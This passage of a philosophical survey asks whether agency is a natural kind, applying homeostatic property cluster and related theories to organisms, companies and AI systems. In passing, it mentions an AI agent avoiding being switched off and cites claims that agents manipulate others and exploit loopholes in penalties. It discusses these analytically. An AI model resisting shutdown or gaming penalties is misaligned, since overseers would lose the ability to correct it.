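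This answers the roulette example, since the fifty reds were not stable in this sense. It also makes kinds relative to a field of inquiry. The birds with the awkward beaks could be a kind for the conservationist but not for someone who studies evolution over a million years. Fields may also differ in how many properties they expect a kind to have and how tightly those properties must cluster. Slater accepts this relativity, as Boyd accepted something similar, but points out that we can still be wrong about whether a cluster is stable enough for a given purpose.

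For agency, his account would require that finding some of an agent's properties in a system makes the others probable, and that this stays true under the changes that matter to whoever is predicting. Valero goes further in *Bare Projectibilism and Natural Kinds*, holding that how natural a kind is depends only on how projectible it is. On that view, agency would need only a good record of supporting predictions.

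### Causes without mechanisms

In *Natural kinds as nodes in causal networks*, Khalidi (2015) takes a position between Boyd's and Slater's, keeping the causes but giving up both the mechanism and the homeostasis. Nothing in a gold bar regulates its melting point or restores its colour, but some of gold's properties cause others. A gold atom has 79 protons and one of the few numbers of neutrons that allow its nucleus to last, which Khalidi calls its core properties. These determine such things as the atom's size and, when enormous numbers of these atoms come together under ordinary conditions, gold's density, yellow colour and melting point of 1,337 kelvin.

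One can draw this as a diagram, with a point for each property or group of properties and an arrow from each cause to its effect. A natural kind is a point from which many arrows lead, directly or through other points. The core properties can be a loose cluster, so a kind can have vague boundaries. Kinds can also be more or less natural depending on how many properties go together and how reliably they do so. Electrons have few properties beyond their mass, charge and spin, but these go together without exception. Tigers have many properties, but these go together less reliably, since many things can stop a tiger from hunting.

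Khalidi's best example is a factory that makes useless widgets at a billionaire's whim. Every widget is made of plastic, weighs exactly one kilogram and is ten centimetres long. These properties always occur together, but only because the blueprint specifies them all, and none of them causes another. Khalidi denies that the widgets are a natural kind. It is harder to see how Slater could exclude them, since someone who found an object with most of these properties could reasonably expect the rest. He could say that no field of inquiry has any use for widgets, but that seems to be a fact about our interests rather than about the widgets.

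AI agents might be like the widgets if developers combined memory, planning and access to tools only because a product specification listed all three. Agency would be a kind in Khalidi's sense only if one or a few properties of agents caused many of the others.

### Bacteria and predators

Some philosophers object to explaining kinds by what holds them together. Ereshefsky and Reydon (2015) argue in *Scientific kinds* that a theory of natural kinds should cover the categories that successful sciences use, and that the HPC theory leaves out many of them.

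Their main example is how microbiologists sort bacteria into species. In the most widely accepted method they describe, microbiologists first build a family tree by comparing a stretch of genetic material that all the bacteria have. Then they mix DNA from two strains and measure how well it pairs up. A similarity of about 70 per cent is normally enough to count the strains as one species. Finally, they compare as many observable traits as they can. The method doesn't involve a theory about what keeps the bacteria alike, and the 70 per cent threshold isn't derived from any theory. Microbiologists want stable groups that are easy to identify.

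But the 70 per cent threshold isn't arbitrary either. It is roughly where similarity in DNA and similarity in observable traits tend to coincide, so knowing about one helps to predict the other. These species look much like stable clusters in Slater's sense. Causes may also explain why the clusters are stable. Ereshefsky and Reydon don't deny this, but they regard such explanations as something philosophers add to a practice that doesn't use them. They are probably right about what microbiologists are trying to do, but the classification might still not work without such causes.

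They also mention Elliott Sober's example of predators, which is more troubling for agency. A spider, a shark and a hawk all hunt, but hunting may not give them enough else in common to form a cluster. Ecologists can still make some generalizations about predators, for instance that their numbers tend to fall after their prey becomes scarce. "Agent" might likewise name something that very different systems do, in which case we would learn little else about a system from knowing that it is an agent.

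Ereshefsky and Reydon propose judging the classification as a whole instead of looking for a cluster. A classification has rules for sorting things and aims the rules are supposed to serve. It picks out natural kinds if the rules serve those aims, if one can test it against the world, and if it keeps producing successful classifications better than its rivals do. The two fruit flies illustrate the last condition. Biologists who sorted by appearance put them in one species, while those who sorted by interbreeding discovered two separately evolving populations.

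On Ereshefsky and Reydon's view, agency would be a natural kind if sorting systems into agents and non-agents served some science's aims better than rival ways of sorting them. They don't think those aims have to include induction. A category could therefore pass their test without helping anyone predict what an unfamiliar system will do, and such predictions are much of the reason for wanting a category of agents.

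### What stability leaves out

Slater's account has trouble with a common form of induction, generalising a newly discovered property from one member of a kind to others. In 2013 zoologists reported that young planthoppers, small jumping insects, have tiny gears that synchronise their hind legs. Anyone who finds such gears in one young planthopper should expect them in others, because something so intricate is unlikely to be peculiar to one insect. Genes, development or natural selection must have produced the gears, and other planthoppers share these. But the gears weren't among the known properties of planthoppers, so the fact that those properties occur together gives no reason to expect gears in other planthoppers.

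Slater could reply that when zoologists find a complicated organ in one member of a species, they nearly always find it in the others, and that this is itself a stable pattern. This seems a good reply for insects, but it depends on long experience with species, and we have no comparable experience with new types of system. AI systems come into existence very differently from dogs and companies. Knowing only that certain properties go together in dogs and companies therefore gives us a weak reason to expect them to go together in an AI system. We would have a much better reason if we knew what causes them to go together and knew that this cause operates in AI systems too.

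A list of properties also doesn't explain how a thing can remain the same kind of thing while most of its properties change. Solid gold and molten gold, for example, look and behave quite differently. Slater can give a separate list for each state, but we need some knowledge of causes to see why the two lists describe one kind of thing.

In *The causal structure of natural kinds*, Lemeire grants that stable clustering is enough for prediction but argues that it isn't enough for explanation. If someone asks why a certain plastic never turns into a gas, "because it is a polymer" is a good start. Polymers are long chains of repeating units, so heavy that they break up before they can evaporate. In contrast, suppose a patient diagnosed with major depression has suicidal thoughts. In one causal model of the disorder, a depressed mood can lead to such thoughts, and so can feelings of guilt. The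 diagnosis doesn't identify which did so in this patient, and it wouldn't even if every patient with depression had exactly the same symptoms.

Lemeire concludes that a kind can explain a property of its members only if the properties of the kind include a single cause, or a single combination of causes, of that property. So "it avoided being switched off because it is an agent" would be an explanation only if this behavior had the same cause or combination of causes in every agent that showed it. If some agents did it to protect a goal and others because they had learned to finish whatever they started, calling something an agent would not identify the cause.

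### Multiple sclerosis and broken legs

Reintroducing causes also brings back human choices, because someone has to decide where a mechanism begins and ends and how much detail to include. Khalidi's diagrams require such choices too. For example, gold's melting point depends on pressure, and a diagram can show that pressure as part of the kind or as a background condition.

De Canson thinks this is harmless, at least for diseases. In multiple sclerosis, immune cells damage myelin, the sheath around nerve fibres, and attract other immune cells that damage more of it. This explains why patients lose vision when the optic nerve is affected, why lesions show up on their scans, why drugs that dampen the immune system often help, and why disability tends to increase. In one form of the disease, the body partly repairs the myelin and symptoms ease for a time, while in another the body never repairs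 it. Whether these are two diseases or two forms of one disease depends on how much detail one includes in describing the mechanism, and doctors sometimes treat them as one and sometimes as two. But no level of detail would make multiple sclerosis and heart disease a single disease, because no mechanism produces only those two.

This is a good answer to the worry that mechanisms make kinds a matter of convention. It doesn't show that every kind needs a mechanism, but de Canson claims only that if diseases are natural kinds, they are kinds with mechanisms. A broken leg is an awkward case because it is a state, not a process, and so has no mechanism in the required sense. De Canson replies that doctors don't call injuries diseases, which is true but seems a convenient way to exclude the case. De Canson handles iron deficiency, another awkward case, better. Low iron without symptoms isn't a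 disease on this account, but it becomes part of one when it reduces the blood's supply of haemoglobin and deprives the tissues of oxygen.

If agency had to meet the same standard, a common type of mechanism would have to produce the other properties of agents in every clear case. This is demanding because, although a dog's brain and a company's board of directors might count as one type of mechanism under a sufficiently abstract description, the description would also have to be detailed enough to explain something.

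### Valleys and tipping points

On all these accounts, we look for what the members of a kind have in common at a given time. Serpico and Guala (2025), in *Natural Kinds as Homeorhetic Dynamic Systems*, propose that for many kinds we should instead look at where the members are heading. "Homeorhetic" comes from the Greek for "similar flow". They use the biologist Conrad Waddington's picture of a ball rolling down a landscape of branching valleys. A small push won't get the ball out of its valley, and once it has passed a fork, it can't easily go back and take the other branch.

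One of Serpico and Guala's examples is the growth of farming states, based on a theory by Jack Goldstone and Peter Turchin. A growing population produces a surplus, and rulers and landowners invest part of it in roads and irrigation, which leads to more growth. But the ruling class also grows and spends more, until the surplus begins to shrink. Some states then collapse, others go through long conflicts among their elites, and others conquer new land and start growing again. States compared by size or wealth at one moment form a continuous range with no obvious place to divide it. But two states in the middle of the range may be on different paths, and Serpico and Guala treat these paths as the kinds.

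Cancer is another example. The cells of a single tumour can differ greatly, and the disturbance that started the cancer may no longer sustain it. But the cells share a course of development that is hard to reverse.

For agency to be such a kind, systems would have to reach a tipping point after which they kept developing in a common direction despite small disturbances. Agency would then have a real boundary, even if the systems existing at any one time showed every degree of it. A thermostat would not be a borderline case, because it isn't developing.

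It is hard to tell which path a system is on. Serpico and Guala admit that it is often practically impossible to say exactly when a tipping point occurred. They think we can assume that there was one, just as we know that a tornado must have started at some moment. That may be enough for a historian, but a person who has to decide today whether to trust a new AI system can only compare its current properties with those of earlier systems, which means she is again relying on a cluster.

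Agency could meet some of these standards and fail others. It could be a stable cluster, for example, without having any one mechanism.

| Account | What one must show about agency | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Boyd, with "mechanism" in his broad sense | Some causal process keeps the properties of agents together, or some of the properties favour the others | The properties go together only by chance, or only because of how people chose the cases |
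| de Canson's standard for diseases | A common type of mechanism produces the other properties in every clear case | Clear cases have no mechanism in common at any level of detail that explains anything |
| Slater | Some of the properties make the rest probable, and would still do so under the changes that matter | Some of the properties tell us little about the rest, or stop doing so when relevant conditions change |
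| Khalidi | One or a few core properties cause many of the others | The properties occur together but do not cause one another, as with the widgets |
| Ereshefsky and Reydon | A testable classification that uses agency serves its aims better than its rivals do | Its rules do not serve its aims, or a rival classification does better |
| Serpico and Guala | Systems pass a tipping point and then develop in a common direction that is hard to reverse | Systems gain and lose the properties gradually and easily |

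## Which properties would make up agency, and who has argued that they form a kind?

Boyd, Slater and Khalidi disagree about what holds a kind together, but all of them would expect someone who thinks agency is a kind to say which properties belong to it. Several authors have listed such properties, but most were trying to define or measure agency, so their lists need some sorting before anyone can use them to test for a cluster.

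### A beetle in a hat

The shortest list comes from biology. Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as Internal Control*, adopt Nagel's two marks of goal-directedness, persistence and plasticity, and illustrate them with a dung beetle. After getting its ball of dung, the beetle has to leave the pile before another beetle steals the ball. It can start from any side of the pile, and it keeps to its course over stones, through grass and across an experimenter's hand. The beetle steers by polarised light in the sky. When researchers fitted beetles with headshields that blocked the view overhead, they could no longer find their way out.

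Babcock and McShea conclude that goal-directed behaviour depends on guidance from something larger that surrounds the thing it guides, which they call a field. By this standard, even a rock falling down a well is very slightly goal-directed, since gravity directs it to the bottom. They think agency also depends on whether the guidance comes from inside. A swimmer in a rip current moves away from the shore because the current guides her. If another swimmer heads out to sea to escape noisy children, her own wish for quiet guides her. They suppose this wish is a large pattern of activity in her brain, with smaller motor centres inside it.

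On this view, agency comes in degrees, depending on how many levels of guidance a system contains and how deeply they are nested. A bacterium that swims towards food has a little agency because, unlike a rock, it controls a part of itself, its flagellum.

### Cliffs, kittens and tremors

In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) start by describing an agent as doing something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in a particular environment. They hope nobody will dispute this description, and they derive from it three conditions that they hold to be individually necessary and jointly sufficient for agency.

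The first property, individuality, requires the system to mark itself off from its surroundings, without an observer doing it. A living cell does this by constantly rebuilding itself and its membrane. A table, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. Barandiaran and colleagues think that people usually call a robot an agent on similarly weak grounds, namely that its parts are attached to each other and it does something its designer wanted.

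Interactional asymmetry means that the system must be an active source of what happens between it and its environment. This is hard to define precisely. An agent need not supply the energy for its actions, since a gliding bird uses the wind's energy and is still doing something. Statistical signs that changes in the system come before changes in the environment may not identify agency either, because a person who dives off a cliff moves in almost the same way as one who falls, except for a split second at the start.

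Barandiaran and colleagues therefore settle for a weaker condition, which they express in three equations:

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q

Here S is the state of the agent, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The first two equations are symmetrical, since the agent and the environment each change depending on both. The third is asymmetrical, because the agent's own state changes some of the conditions, p, during an interval T. Before the jump, the diver is standing on solid ground. A few muscle movements put her in free fall, and after that gravity causes nearly all of her motion. The environment doesn't typically change the conditions in this way, although it can by accident.

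The remaining condition, normativity, is that the system must regulate its interactions according to its own norms, so that it can succeed or fail. The tremors of Parkinson's disease come from the person's own body, but they aren't actions because they don't serve any norm. When a mother cat pulls her kitten close to keep it warm, the warmth serves the kitten's own norms, but the mother is the one acting. A bacterium swimming towards food meets all three conditions.

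The three conditions are a set of necessary and sufficient conditions, so they give an exact definition and not a cluster. But Barandiaran and colleagues think the conditions support one another and have a common source in how the system is organised, and they deny having just made a list to fit our intuitions. This is much closer to Boyd's idea. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) still understands agency as a form of organised autonomy, and applies this view to everything from protocells to humans.

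Boyd requires the properties in a cluster to go together contingently, but Barandiaran and colleagues say that asymmetry and normativity would make little sense without an individual to have them. If so, the fact that everything with its own norms is also an individual is not evidence for a cluster. The link between asymmetry and normativity is a better candidate for a contingent one, because the tremors and the kitten show that either can occur without the other.

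### Eight dials

In *Naturalising Agent Causation*, Potter and Mitchell (2022) aim to show that an organism as a whole can cause things, and that we needn't attribute everything it does to its neurons or its surroundings. They propose eight criteria for agent causation.

- Thermodynamic autonomy: a boundary, such as a cell membrane, helps to keep the system out of equilibrium with its environment.
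- Persistence: the system lasts long enough to have effects. Organisms do so by constantly replacing their own material, whereas a rock lasts because it is hard and inert.
- Endogenous activity: the system is active even when nothing outside prompts it. In brain imaging studies, the activity specific to a task typically amounts to only 1 or 2 per cent of the background activity in the relevant areas.
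- Holistic integration: the parts depend on the state of the whole. How a bacterium responds to food depends on its metabolism as well as on the receptor that detects the food.
- Low-level indeterminacy: physics at the smallest scale doesn't fix what the system will do next.
- Multiple realisability: different microscopic arrangements can have the same effect. Many neurons fire if enough signals arrive within a short time, whatever the exact timing of each.
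- Historicity: to explain why the system responds as it does, one has to look at its past, including its evolution and what it has learned.
- Agent-level normativity: things are good or bad for the whole system and not for its parts. A neuron doesn't feel a reward, but the animal does.

Potter and Mitchell treat these criteria as dimensions, so a system can score high on some and low on others. Different systems would then have different "agency profiles", and an individual's profile might change over its life. They also say that the criteria overlap and depend on one another, and that the list may not be complete. This resembles a property cluster, except that they also call each criterion a necessary condition, while a member of one of Boyd's clusters can lack any one of the properties.

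Not all eight criteria could belong to a useful cluster. According to Potter and Mitchell, low-level indeterminacy is true of every physical system, so although it may matter for their argument about causation, nobody can learn anything from finding it in a new system. They meant the criteria to answer philosophical objections to the idea that organisms cause their own actions, and criteria that do this need not help anyone make predictions.

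Biologists and philosophers also use "persistence" to mean different things. For Babcock and McShea it is the tendency to get back on course after a disturbance, while for Potter and Mitchell it is the tendency to go on existing. A guided missile is very persistent in the first sense but not very persistent in the second.

### Rats, utilities and resources

The word "agent" is similarly ambiguous. Okasha distinguishes four concepts of an agent used in different fields.

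A minimal agent is anything that does things, rather than just having things happen to it. The philosopher Fred Dretske contrasted a rat that moves its paw towards a lever with a rat whose paw a scientist moves. Hearts and mitochondria are minimal agents, but a species isn't, since extinction is something that happens to a species.

The concept of an intelligent agent comes from AI and covers anything that senses its environment and changes its behaviour in response, including thermostats and practically all organisms. More advanced agents learn from experience, pursue goals or plan ahead.

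In economics, a rational agent is one whose choices maximise its utility, a number that represents how much it prefers each option. The agent doesn't have to calculate anything. In the simplest case, its choices only have to be consistent. For example, if it prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, it must also prefer tea to water. Researchers have tested whether rats, pigeons and insects choose consistently.

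Finally, an intentional agent acts because of its beliefs, desires and intentions. This is the usual concept in the philosophy of mind, and it excludes bacteria. Okasha thinks that none of the four concepts captures what is distinctive about organisms, because some parts of organisms, such as the immune system, are also flexible and goal-directed. He suspects that the missing property is autonomy, which Barandiaran and colleagues set out to describe.

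A typical list from AI safety starts from the economists' concept of an agent. Arbital's *Standard agent properties*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes agents that have probabilistic models of the world and update them on new evidence. They have preferences that a utility function can represent, and they choose actions by their expected consequences, although they lack the computing power to consider every possible action. They use limited resources efficiently and look for ways around obstacles. They also predict what other agents will do, and try to coordinate with them, manipulate them or hinder them. If someone penalises them, they may look for loopholes that the penalty's designers did not foresee.

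The entry adds that a real agent is part of the physical world, so it may be able to alter its own hardware or build other agents. It needn't have a single body, since its sensors and its decision-making can be in different places.

### What the lists have in common

The table compares the five sources. Each entry gives roughly the term the source uses for the property, and a dash means the source doesn't list it.

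| Property | Babcock and McShea | Barandiaran and colleagues | Potter and Mitchell | Okasha's four concepts | Arbital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals or norms | Persistence and plasticity | Normativity | Agent-level normativity | Advanced intelligent agents; rational and intentional agents | Preferences over states of the world |
| Activity from within | Internal guidance | Interactional asymmetry | Endogenous activity | Minimal agent | – |
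| Learning or updating | – | – | Historicity | Advanced intelligent agents | Updates its models |
| Beliefs and desires, or something like them | Wants, in the case of people | – | In animals with nervous systems | Intentional agent | Models and preferences |
| Maintaining itself | – | Individuality | Persistence | – | – |
| Choices that fit a utility function | – | – | – | Rational agent | Utility function |
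| Nested levels of guidance | Main condition | – | – | – | – |
| Low-level indeterminacy | – | – | Listed | – | – |
| Predicting and influencing other agents | – | – | – | – | Listed |

Goals or norms appear in every column, and activity that comes from within the agent appears in all but one. That exception is slight, because an agent that chooses its actions by their consequences is presumably a source of activity. Learning and states that resemble beliefs and desires also recur across fields. But self-maintenance belongs to the tradition that starts from living things, and consistent preferences belong to economics and the parts of AI that borrowed from it.

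The accounts agree less about goals than they seem to. Babcock and McShea can tell that the beetle has a goal by watching where it goes. Barandiaran and colleagues require that success or failure matter to the system itself, which in the simplest cases means that failure threatens its existence. For Arbital, a goal is a ranking of possible worlds with numbers attached. A chess program has goals in Arbital's sense, but losing a game does it no harm. If these are three different properties, we would need evidence that they tend to occur together, which is easy to forget when all three are called "goals".

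A reasonable list of candidates would therefore include self-initiated activity, flexible pursuit of an outcome, learning, internal models, and stable preferences. The list should also include self-maintenance as a property to test for but not require, because requiring it would exclude most AI systems before anyone had looked at what they do.

### Romeo and the iron filings

Some philosophers have argued that agents, or their actions, form a natural kind. In the fullest argument that uses Boyd's theory, *Free actions as a natural kind*, Deery (2019) argues that free actions are an HPC kind, and that we often act freely as long as we have enough features that are related in the right ways to each other and to the world.

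Deery begins with paradigm cases, which are actions that seem to show the most sophisticated goal-directed agency humans typically exercise, often in situations where people want to know who is morally responsible. Accepting one of two job offers after thinking them over for a week would presumably qualify. Deery can't use a definition to choose these cases, because what free actions have in common is supposed to be something we discover.

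Deery uses equifinality, which is reaching the same end by different routes and is close to what Nagel called plasticity. Deery's examples come from William James. Iron filings move towards a magnet, but if a card is in the way, they press against it and stay there. Romeo also moves towards Juliet, but if a wall is between them, he climbs over it or finds another way. People readily notice this difference, even without a theory of what is going on inside Romeo.

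Equifinality also comes in degrees. Deery and Eddy Nahmias measure its strength by how stable the relation is between the result of an agent's thinking and whether the agent reaches its goal. The relation is very stable if, for example, a person's decision to visit a friend would get her to the friend's house despite a cancelled train, a closed road or a wrong address.

The argument then gets from the meaning of a phrase to the existence of free will. Deery, in *Reference and Free Will*, sets it out in three steps:

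1. "Free action" refers to something, and so free actions exist, if and only if the paradigm cases are a natural kind.
2. The paradigm cases plausibly are a natural kind.
3. Therefore free actions plausibly exist.

Step 1 depends on the view, defended in *Naturally Free Action* (Deery 2021), that a concept can refer even if most of what people associate with it is false. Many philosophers assume instead that most of it must be true. On that assumption, if people think that free actions can't have prior causes that determine them, and it turns out that all actions do, then there are no free actions. Deery disagrees. People who thought that whales were fish still talked about whales, because they had encountered some whales and the animals were of one kind. Similarly, we could be talking about free actions while being badly wrong about what they are.

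In the best-known objection, Martians have implanted a device in every human brain at birth and used it to control all our choices. If "free action" refers to whatever unites the paradigm cases, it would seem to refer to actions under Martian control, yet most people would say that nobody in this story acts freely. Deery, in *Free Choices Are a Natural Kind*, regards this as the central obstacle to such views and thinks the cluster account overcomes it. One possible reply is that remote control might disrupt the relations between our capacities and the world. Deery also points out that philosophers disagree about covert manipulation that works through a person's own reasoning, so it isn't obvious what a theory should imply about it.

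Step 2 would need evidence about agents. Deery's book adds an account of prospection, the ability to imagine possible futures in order to decide what to do, which may plausibly link the capacities involved in free action. But the argument is of limited help in deciding whether agency in general is a kind. Deery builds on the view that agents are a natural kind, so the argument can't be independent evidence for that view. It also starts with human beings at their most reflective. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, observes that philosophers who start from intentional human action struggle to say anything positive about simpler forms of agency. Free actions could be an HPC kind even if dogs, companies and bacteria had little in common.

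### Raccoons and hidden natures

Deery builds on a view that Andrew Sims defended in *The essence of agency is discovered, not defined*. On this view, agency is like water, whose nature chemists had to discover.

Sims describes his case as an argument from "minimal mindreading". The phrase echoes *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind*, in which Butterfill and Apperly (2013) ask what someone could represent that would let her track other people's beliefs and perceptions, within limits, without representing beliefs and perceptions as such. For example, a small child might track which toys her father has seen without having any notion of belief. If people use a simple ability like this to pick out agents, they can do so long before they have a definition of agency.

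Shaun Nichols reaches a similar conclusion about the concept of a "mentalistic agent" (roughly, something with a mind). He argues that people treat being such an agent as a matter of having a hidden essence, a factor they think all such agents share and nothing else has. A small survey supports this account of what people mean by an essence. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether an unspecified trait was the essence of a raccoon. The average rating was 2.69 for a trait that all raccoons share with all skunks, 4.0 for a trait that most raccoons and no other animals have, and 6.58 for a trait that all raccoons and nothing else have.

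Nichols uses theories of learning to explain why the concept of an agent isn't tied to any particular trait. He suggests that people may look for an essence behind the visible traits partly because agents keep pursuing goals after large changes in appearance, such as the loss of a limb.

Even if Sims and Nichols are right about the concept, it doesn't follow that agents have a common nature. People can use a concept on the assumption that it picks out a hidden nature when there is none, or more than one, as with "jade". Similarly, Nichols's participants clearly expected raccoons to have an essence that all of them share and nothing else has, but biologists have good reasons to doubt that species have such traits. Rakoczy and Cacchione (2018) describe how this way of thinking helps people make inductions but also makes it harder for them to understand Darwin, because it leads them to see species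 as more uniform and unchangeable than they are.

According to Rose's *Mentalizing Objects*, people also naturally look for intentions and goals in events that involve no agents. A habit this broad could have been useful to our ancestors whether or not the things it picks out have anything deep in common.

The failures of existing definitions don't show that agents have no common nature. Elijah Millgram thinks that "agent" is a family resemblance word like "game", partly because every interesting claim about what all agents share seems to have exceptions. Walden (2018), in *Nature, agency, and the nature of agency*, replies that these claims may be failed attempts to find the right account. We can be fairly sure that games have no hidden nature because people invented them, but the two sides disagree about whether agency has one.

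Millgram makes a more interesting argument by comparing agents to computer programs. Structured programming, in which a program consists of separate modules, was an achievement, and it would be silly to ask whether every program must by its nature be written that way. Perhaps ways of organising action are also inventions, and we should ask which ones we can build and what they are good for. Walden takes this idea seriously and compares agency to art, whose nature people continually contest. But even if people keep inventing new forms of agency, the inventions might have a lot in common, just as the many kinds of bridge that engineers have invented all have to hold up a load.

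### "An empirical cluster"

AI researchers tend to be less interested in what the word means. The forum participant's description of agents as "an empirical cluster" sounds very like Boyd's view. Another commenter, in a discussion of goal-directedness, recommended treating agency as "a nebulous cluster of traits" and thought we should no more expect a formal definition of it than of tables or democracy. *Agency from a causal perspective*, a post on the AI alignment research site Alignment Forum, maintains that bacteria, football teams, governments and the characters that language models play all share some fundamental features, beginning with the freedom to choose between options.

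The commenter who mentioned tables and democracy also proposed that researchers work out which kinds of thinking, such as making long-term plans, make an AI system dangerous in the way we associate with agency. Researchers would then look for the traits that add a lot to the danger but little to the system's abilities, and try to train systems without them. This plan is sensible, but it assumes the traits can be separated. If some cause strongly binds them together, training away one of them might fail or might also remove useful abilities.

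These remarks are only claims that the properties go together. Boyd's claim also requires a mechanism that keeps them together. de Canson identifies one for diseases, but none of these remarks includes one for agency. They also don't establish the stability that Slater requires. Tables are a discouraging comparison, since they have a lot in common mainly because people want surfaces to put things on.

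Some AI researchers deny that agency is a natural kind. The forum post *Agency is not a natural kind* argues that agency is a useful concept we have made for understanding a mess of impulses, heuristics and other processes. The writer worries that if we regard agents as a fundamentally different type of thing, we will assume that they must all end up maximising a utility function. The writer compares agency to the philosopher Derek Parfit's view of personal identity, as a convenient summary of other facts that works well in ordinary cases but can mislead us in strange ones.

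When a commenter asked what "natural kind" meant here, the writer answered that there should be a clear boundary, or a clear property that everything has to some extent. Boyd's theory was designed to require neither, so the post isn't evidence against agency being an HPC kind. The writer also suggests that agency emerges from simpler things such as maintaining a boundary, modelling oneself and processing information, which a defender of the cluster view could accept.

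Another commenter proposed a cause, though only in one sentence of a forum thread. They replied that evolution and reinforcement learning make agency a rather natural concept, especially for organisms that can move, sense and manipulate things.

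## What could keep the properties of agents together?

If agency is a homeostatic property cluster kind, something must explain why self-initiated activity, flexible pursuit of an outcome, learning, internal models, stable preferences and perhaps self-maintenance tend to occur in the same systems. There are several candidates, ranging from natural selection, which acts on populations over many generations, to metabolism, which acts on a single cell from minute to minute. None explains all six properties, and some explain only one or two.

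### Natural selection and shared descent

Natural selection can keep properties together when each is more useful in the presence of the others. A flagellum uses energy, and a bacterium that can't detect food will swim away from it as often as towards it. Detecting food is useless to an organism that can't move or respond in some other way. Remembering where food was helps an animal that can return there, but not an adult barnacle, which can't leave its spot.

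Sea squirts lose several of these properties at once. The larva has a tail, a light sensor and a simple nervous system, which help it find somewhere to settle. After attaching to a rock, it absorbs the tail and much of the nervous system, since an animal that filters its food from the water has little use for them.

Selection can also produce similar behaviour in very different bodies. In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda compares a cheetah chasing a gazelle with an amoeba hunting other single-celled organisms. If the gazelle had turned left, the cheetah would have turned left too. The amoeba has no legs or brain and finds its prey by following chemicals, but the pattern of chase and escape is much the same.

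Shared descent explains less. The white blood cells that hunt bacteria in our bodies crawl much as amoebae do, probably because both inherited the machinery from a common ancestor. But the cheetah's legs, eyes and brain evolved long after its lineage separated from the amoeba's, and descent can't explain what a dog has in common with a company.

Selection preserves a property only while it increases fitness overall. McShea (2023), in *Evolutionary trends and goal directedness*, describes the white-throated rail, a bird from Madagascar that settled on the island of Aldabra. The island probably had no predators, and the rails there lost the ability to fly. They died out when the sea covered the island. After it re-emerged, rails from Madagascar settled it again and also lost the ability to fly. Selection could break up agency's cluster of properties just as reliably wherever those properties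 reduce fitness overall. Oak trees, for example, have far less agency than squirrels and have flourished for millions of years.

Selection also requires things that reproduce and pass on their traits. Companies compete, and many go bankrupt, but a successful company rarely has offspring that resemble it. Developers copy features from one AI system to the next, but they choose which ones, so their reasons explain more about which features stay together than the analogy with evolution does.

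### Feedback and self-maintenance

Feedback works within a single system. A thermostat, for example, measures the temperature, compares it with a target and switches the heater on or off. McShea traces the idea that feedback explains goal-directedness in general to a 1943 paper by Arturo Rosenblueth and colleagues. Feedback explains how a system can get back on course after a disturbance, and why systems that do this both sense and act. But a thermostat doesn't learn, plan or start anything new, so feedback alone doesn't give a system those properties.

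Living things need a great deal of feedback because they fall apart without constant repair. The organisational account of agency, which Barandiaran and colleagues helped to develop, starts from this fact. A cell's membrane keeps its enzymes together, and the enzymes help to make the membrane, so each part depends on others that depend on it. The cell also has to take in energy and material. On this account, agency consists in some of the cell's parts controlling that exchange, as when a flagellum moves a bacterium towards food.

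If this is right, self-maintenance connects several of the properties on the list. A system that has to keep rebuilding itself must be active even when nothing disturbs it, and things can go well or badly for it. If its surroundings change, it must also adjust what it does. In this respect, a company that has to earn money to pay the people who keep it running is more like a cell than a chess program is. But plenty of organisms maintain themselves without planning, so the account doesn't explain the more sophisticated properties, such as planning.

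Fulda has two objections to the view that an animal's goals are just whatever it needs to go on existing. First, an animal can fail to catch an insect, or fail to cool itself slightly, and survive. On this view, it wouldn't have failed at anything in such cases. Second, the view explains an action by its contribution to survival, whereas a goal explains what the animal would have done if things had been different. A cheetah chasing a gazelle doesn't have to turn left to survive, but it does have to turn left to catch that gazelle once the gazelle has turned left.

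The rival account, which Fulda calls dynamical or ecological and associates with the philosopher Denis Walsh, starts with behaviour. On this account, a goal is any state that a system tends to reach flexibly and despite disturbances. The system draws on a repertoire of responses, depending on what its surroundings offer or threaten. What they offer depends on the organism as well. Glucose, for example, has the same chemistry for every organism but is food only for those that can digest it. The account describes the cheetah's behaviour well, but it treats the inside of the animal as a black box and so doesn't identify what causes that behaviour.

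Fulda proposes using both accounts in two stages. Biologists first identify a pattern of behaviour, then look for the physical organisation that produces it. Fulda models this approach on how physicists treat viscosity. They can describe how honey, water and milk flow without mentioning the different molecules in each. Fulda thinks agency is a "universality class", the physicists' term for systems that behave alike on a large scale despite such differences.

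This combines the two accounts in an attractive way, and it resembles Boyd's distinction between defining a kind by its role and finding out what fills that role. But viscosity is a single property. If we know that honey is viscous, we can predict how it will pour, but not whether it is sweet. If agency were like viscosity, seeing a system pursue one outcome flexibly would give us little reason to expect it to learn or model its surroundings. The cluster view needs causes that connect the pattern of behaviour to other properties.

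Fulda also denies that missiles and thermostats are agents, because their designers chose their goals. The first stage does not seem to justify this, since a missile follows its target in the same way no matter who chose the target.

### Guidance from larger structures

McShea and Babcock think the source of goal-directedness is usually outside the system. They call this outside source a field, and one of their examples is the polarised light that dung beetles steer by. McShea stresses that field theory is an empirical claim, not a definition. The claim is that all the goal-directed systems we know of are inside larger structures that guide them.

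Nagel listed persistence and plasticity as two marks of goal-directedness, and field theory gives a single reason why they should occur together. A sea turtle, for instance, uses the Earth's magnetic field to return to the beach where it hatched. Because the field is present throughout the ocean, it can guide the turtle back after a current drags it off course (persistence) and from wherever it starts (plasticity).

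McShea accepts that other arrangements are possible, but thinks they would be too fragile to be practical. A car could drive to its destination by following a recorded list of every turn of the wheel and press of the brake. It would need no outside guidance, but a small error early in the journey could ruin the rest.

An engineer might reply that a torpedo homing on the sound of a ship gets its persistence from its sensor and controller. McShea agrees about how the torpedo works, but thinks this description obscures the importance of the sound spread through the water. The sound and the torpedo's mechanism both seem necessary. A torpedo without a microphone would pass through the same sound and miss the ship.

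The theory's main weakness is that so much counts as a field. McShea includes a neon sign outside a restaurant, the ecology of Aldabra, and the wall of a balloon, which carries the gas inside along when someone moves the balloon. Slater worries that if almost anything qualifies as a homeostatic mechanism, claiming to have found one means little, and the same worry applies to fields.

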